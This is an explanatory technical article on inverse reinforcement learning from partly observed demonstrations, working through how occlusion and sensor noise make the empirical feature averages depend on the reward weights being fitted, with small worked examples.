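# Inferring rewards from partly observed demonstrations: when feature averages depend on the model being fitted

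## How rewards are inferred from demonstrations, and what a learner may fail to see

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants by watching what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, a number that scores each thing an agent might do, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. IRL starts with the behaviour and infers a reward that would explain it. The observed agent is called the demonstrator, and the system that infers its reward is called the learner.

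People use IRL because rewards are hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway, where a reward for matching speeds captures one aspect of a good merge but leaves out the gaps to keep ahead and behind. A reward also transfers better than a copied habit, since a small change in the environment can make the habit useless while the goal stays the same. An early success was a helicopter controller built on an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight. More recently, *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied IRL to payment fraud.

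The standard definition assumes that the learner sees every state and action of every demonstration. When cameras have blind spots or sensors make errors, that assumption fails, and the learner cannot reliably calculate the average of certain features over the demonstrations.

### Trajectories, features and counts

Most IRL work describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The demonstrator's policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory x, the full sequence of states and actions. The learner usually knows everything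 about the MDP except the reward.

To keep the search manageable, most methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

R(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θₖφₖ(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a)

The designer picks the features φ in advance, and the learner must find the weights θ. For a trajectory x, φ(x) denotes the discounted total of the features along it, and the trajectory's total reward is θ·φ(x). The feature expectation μ(π) of a policy π is the average of φ(x) over the trajectories the policy produces, and the policy's value is θ·μ(π).

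That last identity is why learners match features. A learner whose policy has the same feature expectations as the demonstrator's earns the same reward under the true weights, whatever those are. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, show that if the two feature expectations are within a distance ε of each other and the weight vector has length at most 1, the two policies' values differ by at most ε. Neither result requires the learner to know the true weights, so it can do as well as the demonstrator and still have the wrong ones.

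With complete data, estimating the demonstrator's feature expectation is a matter of counting. Suppose a delivery robot makes three trips of three steps each, with no discounting, and at each step it stands in the hall, on a wet patch of floor, or at the dock. The trips run as follows:

| Trip | Steps | Wet steps | Dock steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | hall, hall, dock | 0 | 1 |
| B | hall, wet, dock | 1 | 1 |
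| C | hall, hall, hall | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The pair (1/3, 2/3) is the empirical feature expectation, written φ̂ from here on. The learner computes it once, before fitting, and it does not depend on θ.

### Choosing among the rewards that fit

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that many rewards explain the same behaviour. The extreme case is θ = 0, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any demonstration. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) distinguish differences between rewards that affect the optimal policy from those that don't. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes the optimal policy, and neither does potential shaping, which adds bonuses that cancel out along a trajectory. Other differences between candidate rewards do change it, perhaps only in states that no demonstration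 visited.

Matching features does not remove the problem, because many patterns of behaviour share the same averages. A very small example shows this. A demonstrator makes one choice and ends in room 0, room 1 or room 2. The only feature is the room number, so φ(x) is 0, 1 or 2. The true probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, which makes the true average

0 × 1/7 + 1 × 2/7 + 2 × 4/7 = 10/7.

A demonstrator who never enters room 1 and ends in room 0 with probability 2/7 and in room 2 with probability 5/7 also has an average of 10/7. So does a demonstrator who avoids room 0 and ends in room 1 with probability 4/7 and in room 2 with probability 3/7.

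Maximum entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008 and Gammelli and colleagues teach in their textbook, considers all distributions over trajectories that reproduce the observed averages and chooses the one with the largest entropy. Entropy, −Σ P(x) ln P(x), measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. Any other choice would build in a preference that the averages do not support. Gleave and Toyer mention a second justification from game theory, which is that this distribution gives the smallest expected log loss when an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those consistent with the data. In the three-room example, the true distribution has entropy 0.956, the highest possible for a distribution with average 10/7. The entropy is 0.598 for the demonstrator who skips room 1 and 0.683 for the one who skips room 0.

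Written out, the program is:

maximise −Σₓ P(x) ln P(x)

subject to Σₓ P(x) φ(x) = φ̂ and Σₓ P(x) = 1

Bogert, Lin and colleagues, in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, a conference paper from 2016, go through the solution for a deterministic MDP. Attach a multiplier θₖ to each feature constraint and a multiplier η to the requirement that probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to P(x) to zero gives

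−ln P(x) − 1 + θ·φ(x) + η = 0,

and therefore

P(x) = exp(θ·φ(x)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σₓ exp(θ·φ(x)).

This model is log-linear, meaning that a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its weighted feature sum. The multipliers that enforce the constraints are the reward weights. The method solves for a distribution over trajectories and produces a single vector of weights, though textbooks sometimes describe it as finding a distribution over rewards. In the three rooms, the model gives probabilities in the ratio 1 : e^θ : e^(2θ). The true ratio is 1 : 2 : 4, so the true weight is θ = ln 2, about 0.693.

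To find θ in general, put the log-linear form back into the problem. What remains is a function of the weights alone, to be made as small as possible:

L(θ) = ln Z(θ) − θ·φ̂

∇L(θ) = Σₓ P(x) φ(x) − φ̂

The gradient of L is the model's feature expectation minus the empirical one. L is also the negative average log-probability of the demonstrations under the model, so maximum-entropy and maximum-likelihood fitting are the same here. Papers that maximise the likelihood, such as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), write the difference with the opposite sign.

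In the three-room example, the model at θ = 0 puts 1/3 on each room and its average is 1, so the gradient is 1 − 10/7 = −3/7 and the learner should raise θ. At θ = 1, the model's average is about 1.575 and the gradient is about +0.147, so θ is too high. The gradient is zero only at θ = ln 2.

The empirical term of the gradient is constant, so the learner computes it only once. But the model's expectation changes whenever θ changes, so the learner has to recompute how a demonstrator with the new weights would behave. Summing over every trajectory is impractical when trajectories are long. Ziebart's algorithm instead works backward from the end to get action probabilities, then forward from the start to get the expected number of visits to each state.

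A constant φ̂ also makes the best fit easier to find. The second derivative of ln Z is the variance of the feature under the model (with several features, their covariance matrix). Variance is never negative, so ln Z is convex, meaning that it curves upward or is straight. The other term, θ·φ̂, is linear in θ when φ̂ is constant, so the difference between the two terms is also convex. A learner that descends to a minimum has therefore found the best fit, wherever it started. This guarantee depends on full observation, because θ·φ̂ would no longer be linear if φ̂ changed with θ.

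When the environment is random, maximising plain entropy also favours the environment's randomness, which biases the fitted behaviour towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart developed in 2010, includes only the randomness of each action given what the demonstrator knew when choosing it. The two methods give the same result in a deterministic environment.

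### Judging a learned reward

The distance between a learner's weights and the true ones is a poor measure of the learner's performance. In the three-room example, where the true weight is ln 2, suppose a robot plans with the learned weight and always heads for the room with the highest reward. With a learned weight of 5, the robot goes to room 2, as it would with the true weight, even though the error is more than 4. A learned weight of −0.1 is off by only about 0.8, but it sends the robot to room 0, the worst of the three.

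Overlapping features cause a further problem. If the designer of the delivery robot had added hall steps as a third feature, the three counts would add up to 3 on every trip. Adding the same number to all three weights would then leave every probability unchanged, so a learner could not tell from any amount of data which set of weights was correct.

Arora and Doshi consider comparing policies instead and find that wanting too, because a disagreement in a single state may be the one that ruins the task. They settle on inverse learning error, the value lost under the true reward by acting on the learned one:

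‖V(π_E) − V(π̂)‖

Here π_E is the demonstrator's policy, π̂ is the policy that is optimal for the learned reward, and V gives each policy's value in each state under the true reward. For the two robots above, if π_E is optimal for the true weight, the error is 0 for the weight of 5 and 2 ln 2, about 1.39, for the weight of −0.1. The error is zero whenever both policies are optimal, even if they differ. Computing it requires knowing the true reward, so researchers can use it in experiments where they set the reward themselves, but a learner in the field cannot.

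### Four kinds of partial view

Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, list several ways a demonstrator and a learner can see different things. Four of them matter here. People often call all four "partial observability", which hides an important difference among them.

Under occlusion, the learner misses some steps and sees the rest exactly. Bogert and colleagues simulate a drone that tracks a fugitive across a grid of twelve sectors and gets no observations from the forested ones. Suppose the middle step of the delivery robot's trip B was hidden and could have been hall or wet floor. The average number of wet steps is then either 0 or 1/3, and the learner cannot tell which by counting.

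With sensor noise, every step is recorded, but the record may be wrong. The learner still gets a definite count, which makes the error easier to overlook. Suppose the robot's floor sensor never misses a wet patch but gives a false alarm on one dry step in ten, on average. The three trips contain eight dry steps and one wet one, so the expected number of wet-floor reports is 1.8 instead of 1, and the expected average per trip is 0.6 instead of 1/3. More demonstrations would not remove this bias. Correcting it requires an observation model, which gives the probability of each record given each complete trajectory.

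Part of an action can also be hidden. Bogert and colleagues had people sort 24 balls, some made of soft clay that a firm grip would deform, into two bins. Motion capture and a video camera recorded where the hand went and which ball it held, but not how hard it squeezed. This is worse than the forest in one respect, because the learner never observes grip force, whereas the drone can learn something about how the fugitive moves under the trees by watching it in open sectors. The learner has only indirect evidence of grip force, such as the fact that a gentle grab takes longer on average.

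In all three cases, the demonstrator followed a complete trajectory x and knew where it was throughout, but the learner has only an incomplete or inaccurate record y of x. The log-linear model of the demonstrator may still be sound, because the defect is in the data.

A demonstrator who sees only part of the world poses a different problem, because the learner's model is then wrong. Suppose the demonstrator in the three rooms cares only about reaching room 2 but faces three unmarked doors, so it ends in each room a third of the time. A learner that sees every room perfectly counts an average of 1, fits a weight of 0, and concludes that the demonstrator has no preference among the rooms. Better cameras would not correct this error, because the demonstrator acted on its beliefs about the doors, while an MDP policy maps actual states to actions and does not represent beliefs.

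The usual tool for such agents is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent receives observations that depend on the state and acts on a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of an agent moving through a 3D scene that perceives only what is in its field of view. Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim extended IRL to POMDPs in 2011. Their learner receives either the demonstrator's policy or the demonstrator's observations and actions, from which it can rebuild the beliefs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes the core of the method as checking whether the agent chose the best action given each belief. The method takes a lot of computation because solving a POMDP exactly is PSPACE-hard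 (nobody knows an efficient method for problems this hard), and Choi and Kim tested it on fairly simple problems. Other difficulties arise when the demonstrator used information that nobody recorded.

For the three cases in which only the learner's view is at fault, the rooms need one more piece of equipment: a camera that covers room 1 and nothing else. The demonstrator behaves as before. In the long run 2/7 of the records show it in room 1, and the other 5/7 are empty, which tells the learner that the demonstrator ended in room 0 or room 2 without telling it which. Let q be the share of those unseen visits that ended in room 2. The average room number is then

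2/7 × 1 + 5/7 × 2q = (2 + 10q)/7.

The true value of q is 4/5, which gives an average of 10/7. But the records are equally compatible with q = 0, which gives 2/7, and with q = 1, which gives 12/7. If q were below one half, the average would fall below 1 and the fitted weight would be negative, as though the demonstrator preferred low-numbered rooms. So the learner cannot determine even the sign of the preference from its counts. It needs a conditional feature expectation, which is the average feature value over the rooms that an empty record allows, with each room weighted by its probability under some model of the demonstrator.

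## How the model being fitted enters the empirical averages

To fill in the unobserved parts of a demonstration, the learner needs probabilities for the demonstrator's behaviour. It can get these only from the model it is still fitting, so the "empirical" feature averages change as the fit proceeds.

### Filling in an occluded run

Under occlusion, each complete trajectory x splits into a part the learner saw, y, and a part it did not see, z. Let P̃(y) be the share of demonstrations that left the record y, and P̃(z | y) the share of those whose hidden part was z. The learner would like to compute

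φ̂ = Σ_y P̃(y) Σ_z P̃(z | y) φ(y, z),

which is the ordinary empirical feature expectation with the demonstrations grouped by record. It can count P̃(y), but it cannot count P̃(z | y), because z never reached its sensors. Wang, Schuurmans and Zhao (2012), in *The Latent Maximum Entropy Principle*, replace the missing share with the conditional probability under the model itself, and Bogert and colleagues made the same substitution for IRL in their 2016 paper:

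φ̂(θ) = Σ_y P̃(y) Σ_z P_θ(z | y) φ(y, z)

The inner sum is the conditional feature expectation for the record y. The whole expression is a filled-in average, and it depends on θ because

P_θ(z | y) = P_θ(y, z) / Σ_z′ P_θ(y, z′) = exp(θ·φ(y, z)) / Σ_z′ exp(θ·φ(y, z′)).

The numerator is the probability of one complete trajectory, and the denominator is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that fit the record. The learner is trying to estimate these same probabilities. The normaliser Z(θ) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the fraction depends only on the relative probabilities of the trajectories that fit the record. A feature's weight therefore affects how the missing parts are filled in only if the feature differs across those trajectories.

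In the three rooms, a run that the camera catches in room 1 has nothing to fill in. An empty record fits room 0, where the weighted feature sum is 0, and room 2, where it is 2θ. The model's probability that an unseen run ended in room 2 is then e^(2θ) / (1 + e^(2θ)), and the filled-in average is

φ̂(θ) = 2/7 + 10/7 × e^(2θ) / (1 + e^(2θ)).

The average changes with θ even though the records stay the same. With θ = −ln 2, the model puts one fifth of the unseen runs in room 2, and the average is 2/7 + 2/7 = 4/7. With θ = 0, it puts half of them there, and the average is 1. With θ = ln 2, the true weight, it puts four fifths there, and the average is 10/7.

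*Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error* (2020) describes a general way to find the range of averages that the records allow without any model. Here that range is 2/7 to 12/7. The unknown probabilities become variables, the records become linear equations (p₁ = 2/7 and p₀ + p₂ = 5/7), and a linear program finds the smallest and largest averages consistent with them. As θ runs from very negative to very positive, the filled-in average passes through every value between those two limits. Filling in with an arbitrary weight therefore adds no information about the average, even though the resulting number looks like a measurement.

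The dependence also takes away one justification for the log-linear model. With a constant φ̂, the log-linear form followed from maximising entropy. When the target average moves with P, the derivative of the entropy program gains a term, which Wang and colleagues work out. For a trajectory x with record y it simplifies to

(P̃(y) / P(y)) × θ·(E[φ | y] − φ(x)),

where E[φ | y] is the conditional feature expectation. The resulting equation has no simple solution, so Wang and colleagues drop the term and restrict the search to log-linear models. A learner that follows them is assuming that the demonstrator's behaviour has this form, and can no longer derive it from the entropy principle.

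### Noisy records and longer tasks

Any part of a noisy record may be wrong, so the record can't be divided cleanly into seen and unseen parts. Bogert, Gui and Doshi (2022), in *IRL with Partial Observations using the Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy*, use an observation model instead. In their first example, someone wants to model the words in a document but has only an audio recording. Software extracts phonemes from the recording, and different accents turn the same word into different phonemes. The probability of a phoneme given a word depends on pronunciation and recording, so it stays fixed while the learner revises its estimate of which words are common.

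Write the observation model as O(y | x). Bayes' rule then gives

P_θ(x | y) = O(y | x) P_θ(x) / Σ_x′ O(y | x′) P_θ(x′),

and the filled-in average becomes

φ̂(θ) = Σ_y P̃(y) Σₓ P_θ(x | y) φ(x).

The model enters through P_θ(x), which serves as the prior. *Notes on Generalizing the Maximum Entropy Principle to Uncertain Data* (Bogert, 2022) shows that occlusion is a special case. When O(y | x) is 1 for every trajectory that fits the record and 0 for the rest, the formula reduces to the ratio for hidden parts.

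In a task with many steps, it helps to see which piece of P_θ(x) the learner lacks. Suppose each step leaves a record yₜ that depends only on the state and action at that step. Then P_θ(x | y) is proportional to the probability of the starting state multiplied, over all steps, by

π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) × T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × O(yₜ | sₜ, aₜ).

The learner knows the transition rule T and the observation model O, but not the policy π, which follows from the reward it is trying to infer. In the test problem that Bogert and colleagues built in 2022, a radio tower listens for pings from a tracker hidden on a fugitive. The fugitive moves among 11 places, and each attempted move succeeds 90% of the time. At each step the tower reports one of 12 signals, either a most likely place or no ping. A learner that knows all these probabilities may still be unable to say where the fugitive probably was when a ping went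 missing, because that also depends on where the fugitive tends to go.

The delivery robot's trip B, with its middle step hidden, shows the size of the effect. Suppose that moves always succeed and that the robot always goes from the wet patch to the dock. If from the hall it steps onto the wet patch with probability 0.2, stays put with probability 0.6 and goes to the dock with probability 0.2, the two possible paths have probabilities

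through the wet patch: 0.2 × 1 = 0.2
through the hall: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12

and the hidden step was wet with probability 0.2/0.32 = 0.625. For a robot that steps onto the wet patch with probability 0.05 and stays in the hall with probability 0.75, the two paths have probabilities 0.05 and 0.15, and the hidden step was wet with probability 0.25. The average number of wet steps over the three trips is 0.208 for the first policy and 0.083 for the second. But how readily the robot crosses wet floor is what the learner was trying to find out from that average.

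### When the records settle an average by themselves

Extending maximum entropy to partly observed data does not always make the empirical feature expectations depend on the learned model, although Bogert and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2022 paper that it "unavoidably" does.

An exception is when each record y determines the trajectory x. Bogert treats this case in his notes. Several records can correspond to the same trajectory, as when either of two cameras in a room may record the run, but no record can correspond to more than one trajectory. P_θ(x | y) is then always 0 or 1, whatever the weights, so the gradient takes its ordinary form.

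The average also doesn't depend on the model when the feature has the same value in rooms 0 and 2, the two rooms that an empty record allows. A feature that is 1 in room 1 and 0 elsewhere averages 2/7, whatever happened on the unseen runs, and a feature that is 0 in room 1 and 1 elsewhere averages 5/7. The camera therefore records enough to measure how often the demonstrator uses room 1, and it fails only for features that distinguish room 0 from room 2.

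A matrix gives the general test. Let A have one row for each possible record and one column for each complete trajectory, with O(y | x) as the entries. For the camera it is:

| Record | Room 0 | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in room 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the vector p holds the trajectory probabilities and r holds the long-run frequencies of the records, then Ap = r. Bogert and Kothe (2023), in *The Principle of Uncertain Maximum Entropy*, point out that the null space of A, the set of vectors d with Ad = 0, describes what cannot be learned from the records. Adding a null-space vector to a p that fits gives another that fits equally well, provided no probability becomes negative. For the camera, the null space consists of the multiples of (−1, 0, 1), which moves probability from room 0 to room 2.

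An average is safe from this ambiguity if the feature is a linear combination of the rows of A. Writing the combination as φ = cA, where c gives each record a score, the average is

φ·p = cAp = c·r,

and the learner can compute it from the record frequencies alone. If φ is not such a combination, there is some d in the null space with φ·d ≠ 0. Moving p a little way along d changes the average and leaves the records as they were. (The move is always possible if every trajectory has some probability, as in a log-linear model.) The room number is the vector (0, 1, 2), and its product with (−1, 0, 1) is 2, so it fails the test. The end-room feature (1, 0, 1) is the second row of the matrix and passes.

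*Sharp Fréchet–Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* (2026) proves this condition for profiles of yes/no answers with some answers missing, where the overall rate of each answer is known from elsewhere. Those rates supply extra rows for the matrix. They determine the average of any score that adds up the answers, but not of a nonlinear "k out of d" score when some answer is sometimes missing. This helps when rewards are built from step-by-step features. If a maintenance log gave the delivery robot's rate of wet-floor contact at each step of the trip, the learner could add up those rates to get the average number of wet steps without reconstructing any trips. It could not get the average of a feature that fires only when a trip includes two wet steps, because the rates do not determine how often wet steps fall on the same trip.

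Records that fail the test may still determine the average when combined with the form of the model. Bogert and Kothe give an example with three states and two signals. The first signal has probability 0.95 in states 1 and 3 and 0.55 in state 2, and it makes up 0.9 of the records. Since 0.95 − 0.4p₂ = 0.9, p₂ must be 0.125, but p₁ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.875. Suppose the only feature is 1 in state 1 and 0 in the other two. A log-linear model must then give states 2 and 3 equal probability, so p₃ is also 0.125 and p₁, which is the feature's average, is 0.75. The learner has to assume a log-linear form to get this number, but it doesn't need a provisional value of θ. In the three-room example, the camera and the log-linear form together leave more than one candidate.

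### Adding a microphone

A second sensor can remove the ambiguity. Put a microphone beside room 0 that operates whenever the camera's record is empty. It reports "near" if the run seems to have ended in room 0 and "far" if it seems to have ended in room 2, and it is right 80% of the time in either case. Four fifths of the unseen runs end in room 2, so the microphone reports "far" on

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

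of them. To recover the share q of unseen runs that ended in room 2, the learner solves 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.68 and gets q = 0.48/0.6 = 0.8. The average room number is then 2/7 + 5/7 × 2 × 0.8 = 10/7, and the calculation has made no use of θ or of the log-linear form.

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* gives it as

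true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where sensitivity is the chance that the test detects a real case and specificity is the chance that it clears a non-case. It breaks down when the denominator is zero, which for the microphone would mean being right half the time. It also repairs the delivery robot's floor sensor, which has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.9. The expected reports were 1.8 in nine steps, a rate of 0.2, and (0.2 + 0.9 − 1)/(1 + 0.9 − 1) = 1/9 is the true rate of wet steps. Three steps per trip bring the average back to 1/3.

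In matrix terms, the microphone replaces the row for empty records with two rows:

| Record | Room 0 | Room 1 | Room 2 | Score c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in room 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Near" | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | −2/3 |
| "Far" | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 8/3 |

The null space now contains only the zero vector, so the records determine the average of every feature. The last column lists the scores that reproduce the room number on average. For instance, a run in room 2 has an average score of 0.2 × (−2/3) + 0.8 × 8/3 = 2. The scores −2/3 and 8/3 lie below and above the range of room numbers to offset the microphone's mistakes.

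Van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, prove the general result for finite sets of outcomes. If the matrix that corrupts the data has a left inverse, meaning another matrix that undoes it, then averaging a corrected function over corrupted samples gives the same expectation as averaging the original function over clean ones. They find that this kind of corruption leaves the rate of learning unchanged and worsens only the constants in their upper bounds. The constants can be large, though. For one run, the variance of the corrected score is

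(2 × 1² + 1.6 × (2/3)² + 3.4 × (8/3)²)/7 − (10/7)² ≈ 1.80,

against 0.53 for the room number itself. The learner needs about 3.4 times as many runs as one that sees every room to estimate the average equally precisely. With a microphone that is right 60% of the time, the scores become −4 and 6 and the factor rises to about 33. Small samples can also give impossible answers. If nine of ten unseen runs happen to produce "far", the estimated share in room 2 is (0.9 − 0.2)/0.6, or about 1.17.

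The microphone settles the average without making the filled-in average independent of the weight. Bayes' rule still mixes each reading with the model's prior. At θ = 0, for example, the model gives room 2 a probability of 0.8 after "far" and 0.2 after "near". The estimated share is 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.608, and the filled-in average is about 1.154. Other weights give other averages:

| Weight used to fill in | Camera alone | Camera and microphone |
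|---|---|---|
| −ln 2 | 0.571 | 0.798 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.154 |
| ln 2 | 1.429 | 1.429 |
| Inverting the matrix, no weight | not possible | 1.429 |

The microphone narrows the spread among these three weights, but an extreme enough weight still overrides any reading, so the filled-in average can come as close as before to 2/7 or 12/7. Under occlusion, filling-in cannot change an average that the records determine. With noise, it can. The dependence that Bogert and colleagues call unavoidable comes from the filling-in formula, and a learner with an invertible observation matrix can use a different formula. φ̂ is then constant and the problem is convex, as in the fully observed case, but the estimate is noisier and relies completely on the observation model being right.

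*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017) describes a real counterpart of the microphone. The learner tries to get through a perimeter that a robot patrols. It can see only part of the patrol, so it also listens to the robot moving, and an observation model links the sound to the robot's state and action. Shahryari and Doshi use the model being fitted to fill in what is missing, instead of inverting a matrix. For whole trajectories the matrix would be enormous, since 20 steps with four actions at each step already allow about a trillion action sequences. Because the features add up over steps, a learner can sometimes invert one step at a time, as with the floor sensor, but only if the sensor's readings differ, at least in their probabilities, from one state to another. In the drone example from 2016, the forested sectors all give the same empty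 reading, so a step-by-step inversion cannot separate them. Grip force in the ball-sorting task is a more promising case. Bogert and colleagues recorded how long each action took, in 12 bands from under 0.3 seconds to over 1.3, and gentle grabs took longer on average. If the learner knows how durations are distributed for each grip, it can use them in place of the microphone's readings.

### Why the dependence is not a bias

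A target that moves with the model may sound circular, as though the learner were grading its own guess. To see why it need not be, consider the likelihood of the records, which is the probability the model gives to what the sensors kept, with everything hidden summed out. For a log-linear model it is

P_θ(y) = Z_y(θ) / Z(θ), where Z_y(θ) = Σₓ O(y | x) exp(θ·φ(x)).

Z_y is the same kind of sum as Z, with each trajectory counted according to how well it explains the record. The average log-likelihood per demonstration is

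ℓ(θ) = Σ_y P̃(y) ln Z_y(θ) − ln Z(θ).

Differentiating the logarithm of such a sum always gives an expectation of φ. From ln Z comes the model's feature expectation, and from ln Z_y the conditional feature expectation for the record y. So

∇ℓ(θ) = φ̂(θ) − Σₓ P_θ(x) φ(x).

The filled-in average minus the model average is therefore the exact gradient of the likelihood, and the dependence of φ̂ on θ requires no correction term. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that a log-linear model satisfies the feature-matching constraints if and only if the gradient of the likelihood is zero.

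Domke (2020), in *Moment-Matching Conditions for Exponential Families with Conditioning or Hidden Data*, derives the same gradient for hidden variables and offers a way to remember it. The data average goes on one side and the model average on the other, and any variable missing from one side is filled in from the other. For example, if a model of the fugitive does not describe where each run starts, the starting places in the model's average come from the data.

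The three rooms allow a check. At θ = 1 with the camera alone, the filled-in average is 1.544 and the model average is 1.575, so the gradient is −0.031 and the weight should come down. The camera's likelihood involves only whether a run ended in room 1:

ℓ(θ) = 2/7 × ln P_θ(room 1) + 5/7 × ln(1 − P_θ(room 1))

Differentiating this directly at θ = 1 also gives −0.031. With every room in view, the gradient would have been −0.147. The occluded records give a gradient with the same sign but a much smaller magnitude, because they carry less information about the weight.

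The general form of the result is known as Fisher's identity. For any model with hidden variables, the gradient of the log-likelihood of a record is the conditional average of the gradient for complete data:

∇ ln P_θ(y) = Σₓ P_θ(x | y) ∇ ln P_θ(x)

*Observed Fisher Information in hidden Markov models* (2026) applies an equivalent statement to hidden Markov models, in which each state in an unseen sequence produces a signal. A demonstrator with a fixed policy and a noisy sensor is one example. The forward–backward algorithm passes through the record once in each direction and computes the conditional probabilities for every step without listing the possible trajectories. According to the paper, similar recursions compute the gradient of these quantities in time of the same order.

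Fisher's identity also shows that when transitions are random and the learner uses maximum causal entropy, the filled-in average minus the model average is zero at the true weights but may not be the exact gradient elsewhere. ∇ ln P_θ(x) then contains both φ(x) minus an average and a term for luck. The luck term compares the future features expected from the state the demonstrator actually reached with those expected before the transition. It averages to zero over unlimited complete demonstrations. Over partial records, it averages to zero once the model reproduces their frequencies, but it need not do so earlier in the fit.

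That the difference is zero at the true weights is what rules out a built-in bias. With unlimited records, a correct observation model and the true θ, the records occur with exactly the frequencies P_θ(y), and

Σ_y P_θ(y) P_θ(x | y) = P_θ(x),

so the filled-in average equals the true one. In the table above, both sensor set-ups give 1.429 at ln 2. A learner goes wrong if it fills in once with a poor weight and never revises the result, or if it settles on another solution of the same constraints.

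It also goes wrong if it differentiates the wrong function. With full observation the learner minimised L(θ) = ln Z(θ) − θ·φ̂. Substituting the filled-in average gives

L̃(θ) = ln Z(θ) − θ·φ̂(θ),

which looks like the natural replacement but is not the negative log-likelihood. Its gradient has an extra term, which Wang and colleagues derive: minus the weights times the conditional covariance of the features. In the three rooms with the camera alone, that term at the true weight is

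−ln 2 × 20/7 × 0.8 × 0.2 ≈ −0.317,

while the rest of the gradient is zero. Bogert and colleagues describe their 2016 fitting procedure as minimising L̃, but strictly each round minimises it with the filled-in average frozen at its latest value. Without the freezing, a learner that started at the true weight of 0.693 and moved downhill on L̃ would drift up to about 1.78, even with unlimited records.

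## Why several rewards can satisfy the same constraints

With every room in view, only one weight makes the model's average room number equal the observed one. With the camera alone, three weights make it equal the filled-in average: ln 2, where both averages are 10/7; 0, where both are 1; and −ln 2, where both are 4/7. A learner that checks only whether the averages agree could stop at any of the three, although ln 2 means the demonstrator prefers high-numbered rooms, −ln 2 means it prefers low-numbered ones just as strongly, and 0 means it has no preference.

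### The latent maximum entropy principle

The constraints come from a program that Wang and colleagues call the latent maximum entropy principle ("latent" is the statistician's word for hidden). Wang, Rosenfeld and Zhao (2001), in *Latent Maximum Entropy Principle for Statistical Language Modeling*, introduced it for text, where the words are visible but the syntax and meaning behind them are not. A convergence proof for the fitting algorithm followed in 2002, and the 2012 paper gives the full treatment. The program is:

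maximise −Σₓ P(x) ln P(x)

subject to Σₓ P(x) φ(x) = Σ_y P̃(y) Σ_z P(z | y) φ(y, z) and Σₓ P(x) = 1

Wang and colleagues also require that y and z not be independent. Apart from this requirement, their method differs from ordinary maximum entropy only on the right side of the feature constraint, where P(z | y) = P(y, z)/P(y) replaces a count. That division makes the constraint nonlinear in P. If a constraint is linear, any mixture of two distributions that satisfy it also satisfies it, so the feasible set (the distributions that meet the constraints) is convex. With a ratio in the constraint, a mixture of two feasible distributions may not be feasible.

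The three rooms are small enough to show the whole feasible set. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the room probabilities, with no assumption that they are log-linear, and let q = p₂/(p₀ + p₂) be the share of unseen runs that the model puts in room 2. The constraint is

p₁ + 2p₂ = 2/7 + 10/7 × q.

Substituting p₂ = q(1 − p₁) and collecting terms gives

(p₁ − 2/7)(1 − 2q) = 0.

A distribution is therefore feasible if it gives room 1 a probability of 2/7, as the camera recorded, or if it gives rooms 0 and 2 equal probabilities. In the triangle of all distributions over three rooms, these conditions form two straight lines that cross. The true distribution (1/7, 2/7, 4/7) lies on one line and the uniform distribution (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) on the other. Their midpoint, (10/42, 13/42, 19/42), lies on neither. Under full observation, the feasible distributions would form a single line, consisting of those with an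 average of 10/7.

Wang and colleagues prove that the result on the 2/7 line holds generally. Every distribution that reproduces the record frequencies is feasible, however it fills in the hidden parts, so the constraint doesn't determine how to divide probability between rooms 0 and 2 on that line. The equal-probability line is stranger because its models satisfy the constraint whether or not they match the record frequencies. A model that splits the unseen runs equally between rooms 0 and 2 fills in an average of 1 and also predicts an average of 1, however often it expects the demonstrator to be in room 1.

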